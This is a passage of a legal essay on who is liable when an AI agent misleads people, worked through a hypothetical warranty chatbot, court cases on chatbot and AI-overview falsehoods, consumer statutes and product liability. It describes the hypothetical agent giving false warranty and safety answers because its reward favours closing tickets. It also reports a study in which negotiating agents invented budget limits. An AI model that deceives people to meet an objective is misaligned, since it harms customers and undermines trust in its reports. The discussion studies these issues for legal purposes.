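| Deceit | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity | Liable only if someone there had it | Very unlikely to be liable, since it told her nothing |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care | Liable if careless, except where courts require business guidance | Unlikely to be liable unless it built the agent for this purpose |
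| Innocent misrepresentation (§ 552C) | None | Not liable, because the answer came after the sale | Not liable, because it sold her nothing |

### Whose knowledge counts?

Deceit also requires that someone had the necessary state of mind. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's test, under which a developer or user of a chatbot commits deceit only if it intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Liability doesn't require anyone to have read each answer. According to Slaughter and May, sufficient knowledge of the statement's "parameters" will do.

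A retailer that instructed its agent to tell every customer that repairs were covered would therefore commit deceit even if nobody there read the chats. It is harder to say what counts as a parameter when the retailer only rewarded the agent for closing tickets. The retailer chose that objective, but it doesn't mention warranties, and the staff may never have considered what the agent would learn to say. The Taskforce's test doesn't settle how much they would have to know.

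An employer can normally be liable without knowing that a statement was false, because vicarious liability makes employers responsible for torts that their employees commit at work. If a human clerk knowingly told the customer something false to close her ticket, the retailer would ordinarily be liable for the clerk's deceit, even if no manager knew. The Taskforce concludes that vicarious liability doesn't cover an AI's own acts. It requires a wrong committed by another legal person, and an AI system isn't one. An employer is still liable for an employee who misuses AI. Someone with a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, is also likely to be liable for harm that AI causes, even without negligence. Nothing suggests that a warranty desk has such a duty. So a retailer that replaces its clerks with an AI agent may escape liability for false statements that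 would have made it liable if a clerk had knowingly made them.

The customer might instead try to prove fraud by combining what different employees knew. For example, an engineer might know that the AI agent says yes too often, while a warranty manager knows that this repair is excluded. English courts have resisted this approach. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects but the agent who described it to buyers did not, and the Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* notes that American criminal courts have sometimes pooled employees' knowledge to convict a corporation, but describes this as an explicit legal fiction.

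The best-known decision on knowledge and software is a Singapore contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). An oversight at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its software off from outside prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, a price B2C2's programmer had set as a fallback for when market data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued the contracts were void because B2C2 knew the buyers were trading by mistake, but no human at B2C2 had been watching when the programs traded.

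The majority in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew or believed, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They did so because the programs were deterministic, meaning that they always respond to the same input in the same way and do only what a programmer wrote. The programmer had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

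This approach is hard to apply to the warranty agent. B2C2's programmer could explain why he had chosen the fallback price, but no engineer wrote a rule telling the agent to say yes to this repair. The nearest equivalent is the decision to reward closed tickets. A court following *Quoine* could ask whether the engineers who made that decision expected it to produce false promises, and when they learned that it had. If they worked for the developer, their knowledge wouldn't automatically count as the retailer's. According to Deka Chambers, the Taskforce cites *Quoine* on a different question, how to judge care in machine-learned software. The Taskforce suggests looking at the data the software learned from and how its makers tested the output.

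Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The retailer therefore can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. But it can still deny that any employee knew the answer was false, because AB 316 doesn't change what the customer has to prove in deceit.

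### Ascribed intentions and objective standards

Some scholars would not require a human to have known the statement was false. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs lack intentions as humans have them, so a rule that depends on intention could make their use immune from liability. They propose that courts, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they would have courts ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably.

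Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law has mental-state requirements. An American who defames a public figure is liable only if they knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened. Ayres and Balkin add that companies shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human. That is a good reply to the Taskforce's view of vicarious liability, under which the retailer gains this advantage.

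The presumption of intent is too broad for deceit. A customer who hears "yes, it's covered" will foreseeably believe it and order the repair, so the agent would count as intending her reliance even if the false answer was a random error. The presumption also doesn't address whether the agent knew the answer was false, which is the part of deceit the customer has trouble proving.

A reasonableness standard works better because a court can examine the retailer's conduct, such as how it tested its agent. But the standard also turns a fraud claim into a negligence claim, which brings back the restrictions on recovering pure economic loss. If a state's courts apply § 552 only to business guidance, the standard doesn't help a homeowner. Ayres and Balkin's argument about liberty doesn't resolve Prosser's concern that one careless statement could produce enormous losses. That concern is more serious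 when an AI agent repeats the same false statement to thousands of people.

Courts would also depart from how they treat human defendants. The ALI Adviser's *Torts* reports that in 2023 the US Supreme Court turned to the common law of fraud to interpret the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The Court focused on what the defendants actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed.

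### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay argue that intent need not be a mental event, and that courts use it as a tool for deciding when a contract binds, who deserves blame and which risks need closer attention. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the particular rule. The system would gain no legal personality, and a human or company would be responsible, much as businesses already answer for agents they have authorised.

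Two experiments tested whether AI agents show the signs from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the researchers introduced missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent changed its methods but kept the same goal throughout, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small fixes didn't work and it had to start over with a new approach.

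In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One agent's goals were low cost and access to the source code, and the other's were high revenue and protection for its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement, and the agents consistently misrepresented their positions, for example by inventing budget ceilings that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that such deception is a predictable result of giving an agent a broad goal.

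The negotiations are useful evidence about what a deployer should expect, because the agents made false statements that served a goal although nobody had asked for falsehoods. But a false budget ceiling is a familiar bargaining tactic, and an agent might imitate it without being inclined to misstate a warranty to a consumer. Gervais and Nay don't report how often each kind of misrepresentation occurred, or whether an instruction to be honest would have prevented it. The experiments also need to be repeated independently, because another AI system, Claude Code, designed and ran them and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering.

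The server experiment provides less support for a finding of deceit. It shows that an agent can hold on to a goal, and the warranty agent may pursue its goal of closing tickets just as steadily. But deceit depends on whether the speaker believed the statement, and persistence is not evidence either way. Better evidence would be that the agent gave the correct answer when it had no incentive to lie, as in KnownLieBench. The theory, like Ward's test, also has difficulty with rigid habits. An agent that says yes to everyone looks less intentional than one that lies only when lying helps, even though the first may mislead more customers.

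Their basis for attributing the agent's misrepresentations to the company is also less settled than they suggest. They rely on the rule that a principal is liable for misrepresentations by an agent with apparent authority. But a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, their main authority for that rule, states that a computer program can't legally be an agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. An American court could still hold the retailer to what the program told customers. It would have to go further to treat what the program "knew" as the retailer's own knowledge and find fraud.

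*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, to use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for their intent, its predictions for their foresight, and its safety design for their care. The customer would still have to find someone at fault, but she could start from the warranty agent's tendency to say yes and investigate who chose the reward and what they had seen in testing.

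### Knowing the rate but not the case

Suppose the developer tests its warranty agent and publishes the results. In 4% of conversations, the agent tells a customer that an excluded repair is covered, because saying so closes tickets. The retailer reads the figure and deploys the agent anyway. Both companies know that about 4,000 customers a year will receive a false promise, as in the earlier example, but neither knows which ones.

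Gervais and Nay's reasoning points towards recklessness, which they define, following American criminal law, as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They suggest that negligence may come to cover only undocumented risks, which would exclude a risk whose rate has been published. But their argument concerns high-risk uses such as healthcare and finance, and awareness of a risk is not enough for recklessness. The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends on how much harm it causes and what it would cost to reduce.

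Recklessness in deceit is narrower still. Under *Derry*, a speaker who honestly believes a statement does not commit deceit, and people can honestly believe something while knowing that they are sometimes wrong. A manager who knows that clerks get 4% of their answers wrong doesn't commit fraud each time a clerk answers a call. American law on intentional physical injury draws a similar line. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* advises courts to treat near-certain harm as intended only when the defendant knew it would happen to a particular person or someone in a small, localised group. A company that builds skyscrapers can predict that some workers will be hurt, but it doesn't intend their injuries.

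The better argument for recklessness is Prosser's rule about speakers who know that they lack a sufficient basis. Assume, as before, that the warranty covers four repairs in five, and that the agent never wrongly says no. Of every 100 customers, 80 get a correct yes and four get a false one. A yes is right in 80 cases out of 84, or about 95%, which seems a fair basis for saying it. Suppose instead that the agent says yes to everyone. It is still right 80% of the time, but only because most repairs are covered, and you can't tell from its answer whether a particular customer's repair is. If the retailer knows this and still lets the agent write "I've checked your warranty", the retailer is claiming knowledge it knows it doesn't have. That is a strong case for deceit, provided the retailer meant customers to rely on the answer.

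The retailer's reason for keeping the agent could also establish the missing state of mind. If the retailer found a cheap way to stop the false promises but rejected it because the promises helped close tickets faster, a court could infer that the retailer didn't care whether the agent's answers were true. The published figure alone would not support that inference.

For negligence, the figure shows that the retailer could foresee the harm, so the dispute is about what it should have done to prevent it. On the earlier assumptions, the false promises cost customers $900,000 a year. Suppose that making the agent quote the relevant clause before it answers would cost $50,000 and reduce the rate of false promises from 4% to 1%. That would prevent $675,000 of losses, so a retailer that doesn't do it is careless. The remaining false promises would cost customers $225,000. If the only way to stop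 them were for staff to check all 81,000 yes answers at $4 each, the checks would cost $324,000, which is more than they would save. On this calculation, a retailer that makes the agent quote the clause but doesn't add staff checks is neither reckless nor negligent towards the customers it still misleads, and they bear their own losses unless they can recover under some other rule.

The hard case is therefore most likely negligence, if a worthwhile precaution existed and the courts allow consumers to recover for this kind of loss. The rate alone is not enough to establish recklessness.

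A rule that treated every published rate as proof of recklessness would also discourage developers from testing. The Taskforce thinks software updates can help create a duty of care, and A&O Shearman raise the similar worry that companies might then avoid issuing them. The law firm thinks this risk is small because failing to fix a known problem also creates liability. Avoiding tests is legally risky too, since courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A retailer that told its staff not to open the developer's test report might look worse in court than one that read it and added a safeguard.

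Publishing an accurate figure generally protects the developer, which has told the truth about its model and said nothing to the customer. But suppose the developer measured a rate of 4%, published 0.4%, and the retailer bought the agent because of the published figure. The developer has then made a false statement of fact to the retailer, which relied on it in a business transaction. The retailer can sue for deceit if the developer knew the true rate. If the developer was merely careless, § 552 covers the retailer's losses, perhaps including whatever the retailer has to pay its own customers.

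## What do consumer law and the chatbot cases say?

The customer may have trouble with each kind of misrepresentation claim. She may be unable to show that anyone at the retailer knew the answer was false, and some courts would reject a negligence claim because her repair wasn't a business transaction. Consumer protection statutes avoid most of these problems by making it unlawful for a business to mislead its customers, regardless of what anyone there knew or intended. But the customer can't always enforce these statutes herself, and fault often matters again when she seeks money.

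### Statutes that don't require intent

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement:

1. a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
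3. the representation is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The warranty answer easily meets this test. A customer acts reasonably when she believes a retailer's support desk about the retailer's own warranty, and the policy statement lists warranties among the subjects the FTC had found material. The FTC would not have to prove that anyone at the retailer knew the answer was false, or that any customer lost money.

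The customer can't sue under section 5, however, and the FTC is unlikely to pursue one $900 repair. Even if it acted on thousands of false answers, it might struggle to get refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of recovering money. If a deceptive practice breaks no more specific rule, the FTC must now generally win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

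Every state also has its own consumer protection statute, and most let customers sue. In Massachusetts, a customer can recover her losses without proving intent. A court must at least double them if the business knowingly broke the law, or if it refused in bad faith to offer a reasonable settlement after she demanded one. California forbids businesses to misstate a consumer's rights under a transaction. But a business there owes no damages if it proves that the violation was an unintentional error, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors, and that it remedied the violation. A retailer could use this defence if it tested its agent's answers and refunded the $900, but probably not if it measured only how many tickets the agent closed.

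The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to give false information that is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It applies before and after a sale, and covers statements about a consumer's rights and about the need for a repair. *UPC Magyarország* (2015) may be the ruling that best fits the warranty customer's case. A Hungarian cable company told one subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, which cost him about €18. The EU's Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't mean to mislead him and he could have found the right date himself.

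Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is the broadest of these rules. It prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be. Businesses can also sue under it. An Australian retailer misled by a developer's published error rate could claim its losses without proving that the developer was careless.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Main remedies | Does it protect businesses? |
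|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | The FTC | Orders to stop; refunds in limited cases | Sometimes, since the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers |
| US state statutes | State attorneys general and, in most states, customers | Orders to stop, damages or refunds, often legal fees | Varies by state |
| EU Directive | National authorities or courts, often at the request of consumer groups or competitors; harmed consumers for their own losses | Orders to stop, fines, compensation | No, although national laws may |
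| Australian Consumer Law, section 18 | The national regulator and anyone who suffers loss | Orders to stop, damages | Yes |

National law can also add a fault requirement to the European rules. In Germany, a consumer group can get an order against a misleading practice without showing fault, but a consumer who wants damages must show that the business acted at least negligently.

The Australian regulator, the ACCC, has used these rules against a company for what its algorithm displayed. Trivago ran a hotel comparison website and advertised that it would help people find the best price. Its algorithm chose which offer to display most prominently, and gave heavy weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. In 66.8% of listings, it put a more expensive offer above a cheaper one. The Federal Court ruled in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and Trivago lost its appeal later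 that year. In 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. The penalties were for breaching related provisions about specific false claims, because a breach of section 18 alone carries no penalty.

Nobody at Trivago picked the individual offers, and that didn't help the company. The case is easier than the warranty case in one respect, because Trivago's staff chose to give weight to payments, while the retailer's staff chose only to reward closed tickets. But the court judged Trivago's conduct by the impression it gave consumers, and by that standard the difference hardly matters.

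New Zealand's regulator interprets its similar statute, the Fair Trading Act, the same way. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the Commerce Commission announced on November 18 that businesses are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, even if they bought the chatbot from someone else. Each breach of the Act can carry a penalty of up to NZ$600,000. The guidance also advises businesses to test their chatbots regularly and keep records that support what they tell consumers. It creates no new law, and a court could disagree with it.

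### Companies whose chatbots misled customers

The best-known chatbot decision closely resembles the warranty case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's web page on bereavement travel, which said customers couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied in time, and got no refund.

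In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal rejected this as a defence because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

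The tribunal applied a negligence rule, but it found Air Canada careless without evidence of how anyone had built or tested the chatbot. Air Canada supplied none, and the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page was enough to establish carelessness. A retailer that produced its test records might have a stronger defence if the records showed that someone had checked whether the chatbot's answers were true.

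The award is also more generous than the American rule for innocent misrepresentation. The tribunal gave Moffatt the difference between the fares paid and the fares the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect. By that method, the warranty customer would recover her whole $900, while under the American rule she would recover nothing. Courts elsewhere needn't follow the decision, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court.

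A German appeal court has since reached a similar result under the statute that implements the EU Directive. Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, used a chatbot to book appointments and answer questions. When users asked about the two doctors who ran the company, it called them "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title neither held. A consumer association sued, and on May 12, 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. It treated the answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, so the association didn't have to find a human who had made the claim. In June the judgment was not yet final and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale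 Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The association didn't ask for compensation, so the case doesn't settle what a misled patient could recover.

### A chatbot that promised compensation

A Chinese case against a developer had the opposite outcome. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the developer, which also ran the chatbot.

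The court dismissed Liang's claim in January 2026. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the judges reasoned that an AI system has no legal capacity and so can't express an intention that binds anyone. The developer also hadn't authorised it to make promises. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the court classed the answers as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove both fault and harm, and he had shown no concrete harm. The judges also warned that strict liability could hold back innovation. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

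The Hangzhou court's reasoning about promises is weaker than its result. A vending machine also lacks legal capacity, yet its owner must deliver the drink because the owner set it up to sell drinks. A better reason for the result is that nobody sets up a general-purpose chatbot to offer its users money. A retailer does set up its support chatbot to tell customers what their warranties cover, so the court's reasoning on authority would help that retailer much less.

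### Why Walters had to prove fault

Most American lawsuits over false statements by AI concern defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The person who sues is the subject of the statement, not the person who believed it. At common law, a publisher could be liable even for an honest and careful mistake, but the Supreme Court changed this to protect free speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which courts call "actual malice". In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court also barred states from imposing liability without fault when a private person sues over a matter of public concern, so these claimants must usually prove at least negligence.

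This requirement was one of three reasons why Mark Walters, a radio host, lost his defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would invent facts (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The court replied that "such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence". Under that rule, a developer would be liable for every error, however hard it had tried to prevent errors. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. He also didn't rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, so he couldn't prove actual malice either.

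The decision supports the view that a company isn't negligent merely because it knows its system's error rate. It is weak evidence of how a court would treat a claimant who can identify a cheap precaution, because Walters identified none. Goldman also worries that OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets the industry standard courts would judge it by.

Walters would have lost anyway. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. The court also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and had seen its warnings, would not have taken the accusation as fact.

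### What changes once someone complains

Later claimants have stronger facts. Some told the company about its system's false statements and then found that the system kept making them, which gives them a way to prove that the company knew.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He then sued Google for $15 million in Delaware Superior Court. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he lists 22 false outputs, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. Google's legal department had received two written complaints from him before the first of these outputs appeared.

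On July 24, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. It asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win if his allegations were true, which is a low bar even by American standards. The court reasoned that his letters might have identified these statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people might have done nothing. To win, Starbuck will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google had actual malice, since an organisation's general awareness isn't enough.

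Starbuck also cites statements by Google's AI as evidence. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having told falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory, which the court called sensational but let through for now. The AI's statements deserve little weight as evidence, much less than the letters. A language model's output is not a reliable account of why its developer trained it as it did, and Starbuck himself argues that this model invents things about him.

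James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois raises a harder question, whether a complaint about one false statement gives a developer notice of later ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results, described Keene in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained to Google, which he says apologised privately. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and on October 14 Keene filed an amended complaint with newer examples. A June 2026 summary again described him as serving a life sentence, and one in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". His complaint to Google gave it notice of the first falsehood but not obviously of the second, since the system writes each answer afresh. While a newspaper can correct a single article,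 a developer may have to prevent a whole family of statements, and courts haven't yet decided how much of that a complaint obliges it to do. Keene's court complaint asks for at least $2.5 million on its first page and, apparently, $250 million further on.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the best claim. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It names customers who cancelled as a result, including one with a $150,000 contract, and puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems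 to have evidence of real losses. The rulings reported so far concern procedure. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted only nine of these suits in US courts by June. As of October 2025, none had ended in an award of damages.

### When a disclaimer helps

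A warning that AI makes mistakes can defeat a claim if it changes what a reasonable reader believes. Riehl had seen such warnings repeatedly and distrusted the answer, so OpenAI's disclaimers helped it both on what the statement conveyed and on whether the company had been careless. Google makes the same argument against Keene. According to Mealey's, it told the court in January 2026 that ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, because disclaimers accompany them. The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. The Delaware court likewise refused to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of their wording and who had seen them.

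A Munich court rejected a similar argument on May 28, 2026. Google's AI Overviews had linked several companies to an alleged fraud scheme, and repeated much the same account after the companies sent Google a formal warning. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal.

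The different outcomes have a good deal to do with the readers. The Georgia court had one experienced user who disbelieved what he read, while the Munich court had to consider everyone who might search for the companies. Users who disbelieve what they read may become less common. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects users to trust AI more as it improves, regardless of disclaimers. Companies may also be warning people less. In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) cites a study in which fewer than 1% of models' answers to medical questions in 2025 included a warning. He compares a general disclaimer to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and drivers shouldn't rely on them.

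A general disclaimer gives the retailer weak protection. The FTC and the Australian courts look at the overall impression a statement leaves, and small print rarely corrects a clear false claim. The customer also can't tell from "AI can make mistakes" which answer is mistaken. If the agent displayed the warranty clause beside its answer, she could see that the clause excluded the repair.

### Deployers and developers

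In these four cases, the deployers, Air Canada and Aesthetify, were held liable for their chatbots, while the developers, OpenAI and the developer in the Hangzhou case, were not. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than the defendant's role. Walters had to meet the American fault requirement for defamation, which didn't apply to Moffatt or to the consumer association. Walters and Liang also had no provable loss. Nobody in the Air Canada or Aesthetify cases asked for the chatbot's supplier to be held liable, so those cases don't show that the supplier would have won.

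The German cases against AI companies suggest that who presents the answer to the public matters more than who developed the model. Google developed the model behind AI Overviews, but it lost in Munich because the court regarded the summaries as Google's own content. A Hamburg court also held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In both cases, the same company or group of companies both developed and deployed the AI.

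It also matters what the chatbot's answer is about. Air Canada knew its own refund policy and Aesthetify knew its doctors' qualifications, so each could have checked its chatbot's answers. OpenAI can't do that for every person a user might ask about. The retailer, like Air Canada, can check answers because it has the warranty.

A developer that only licenses its model to the retailer therefore faces much less risk of a claim from the customer, but consumer statutes still apply to what it tells people about its product. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI, a chatbot company, for "deceptive trade practices", alleging that they had presented chatbots as professional therapeutic tools without proper medical credentials or oversight. He objected to how the companies presented the chatbots, not to any one false answer. A developer that sells a warranty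 agent as "accurate" without having measured its accuracy runs a similar risk, and the retailer could sue in places where the statutes protect businesses.

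## Can a misleading AI system be a defective product?

The customer's misrepresentation claims against the developer are unlikely to succeed, because the developer told her nothing. The developer could still face a product liability claim, which concerns the product itself and can be brought even if the maker told the claimant nothing and didn't sell it to her. But this law developed around products such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and it seldom compensates people who have only lost money.

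Suppose the same customer asks the agent whether she can open her washing machine's drain filter straight after a hot wash. The manual, which the agent can look up, tells owners to let the water cool first. The agent says yes, and the ticket closes. The water scalds her hands, and her treatment costs $12,000. Nothing is wrong with the washing machine, so the agent is the only product that could be defective.

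### The tests for a defect

Most American states follow some version of § 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which LSU Law's *Products Liability* reprints. Under that section, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" must pay for the physical harm the product causes to people or their property, even if the business took all possible care. The section covers only physical harm, so it could apply to the scald but not the $900 repair bill.

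The claimant must first show that the AI system is a product. The later *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It also covers other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Software doesn't clearly fit either part of the definition.

She then needs a defect, of which there are three kinds:

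- a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack;
- a design defect, where every item matches the design but the design itself is too dangerous;
- a warning defect, where the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Every copy of a model is identical, so it is hard to argue that one copy has a manufacturing defect. The scalded customer would mainly argue that the design was defective, because the agent was trained to close tickets and nothing made it check the manual before answering a safety question.

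Courts have two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test favors the customer, since people don't expect advice from a retailer's support desk to get them scalded. But consumers may have no settled expectations about complicated technology, so many courts replace or supplement this test with the risk-utility test, which compares the dangers of the design with the cost of making it safer. Under that test, the claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design.

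Suppose the agent's answers about appliance safety injure 20 customers a year, at an average cost of $12,000 each. Passing these questions to a human would cost $60,000 a year and prevent 15 injuries, saving $180,000, so an agent without that handover has a defective design. Preventing the other five would require staff to review every answer, which would cost $200,000 a year and save only $60,000. Once the handover is in place, the design is therefore no longer defective, and the five customers still injured each year recover nothing.

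A design is defective if *B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*, where *B* is the cost of the safer design, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the expected numbers of injuries without and with it, and *L* is the average loss. A court compares the same amounts when it decides whether a company was negligent, so the design claim is close to negligence even though lawyers call it strict liability. In a design claim, though, the court judges the product and not the maker's conduct, some states count risks that were discovered only after the sale, and a shop can be liable for a design it had no part in. The claimant still has to show what the maker should have built, which requires evidence much like what Mark Walters failed to produce against OpenAI.

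### When a safety feature fails

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor and the American Law Institute's reporter on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that the usual reading of strict liability penalises developers for adding safety features. Lawyers widely assume that § 402A was written with manufacturing defects in mind. The *Restatement (Third)* builds on that assumption. It defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the maker evidently intended. It then treats malfunctions the same way, because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects.

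An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is still injured in the crash, the airbag hasn't malfunctioned. AI developers tend to write their safety features as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the safe outcome itself is what they intend. Every harm the feature fails to prevent then counts as a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable for it, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

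For example, one developer might add a filter meant to stop its agent from contradicting a safety manual, and cut injuries from 20 a year to five. On the usual reading, it must pay for all five. A second developer adds no filter, so its agent works as designed, and its 20 victims have to prove a design defect. They probably can if the filter was cheap, since the first developer's filter is the alternative design they need. If the filter cost more than it saved, they can't, and the second developer pays nothing while the first, which did more than the law required, pays $60,000.

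Geistfeld proposes returning to what he believes § 402A originally meant. On his account, it rests on a warranty that the common law implies for every product. Under that warranty, the maker is liable if the product malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. Unlike the warranty in a sales contract, this one belongs to tort law. The maker can't disclaim it, and the injured person doesn't need a contract. A court would ask whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers expect, and consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect a filter to catch everything.

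His description of the problem depends on treating a goal as a specification, which a court needn't do. A developer that publishes a 1% failure rate for its filter evidently intended to sell a filter that fails 1% of the time, so a failure within that rate doesn't depart from the design. Developers that advertise a safety feature without measuring how well it works face a more serious problem and deserve less sympathy.

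The proposed solution also relies heavily on warnings. If "AI can make mistakes" were enough to lower consumers' expectations, a developer could escape most liability with one line of text, even though it can't formally disclaim the warranty. But Geistfeld requires an adequate warning of the inherent danger, so a notice to check safety instructions in the manual would be a much better defence than a general disclaimer.

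### Public misstatements about goods

Another section, § 402B, covers false statements and requires no defect. A business that sells goods is liable if it misstates a material fact about their character or quality to the public and a consumer suffers physical harm from justifiably relying on the statement. This applies even if the seller was honest and careful. LSU Law's copy gives advertising and labels as examples of ways to make such a misstatement.

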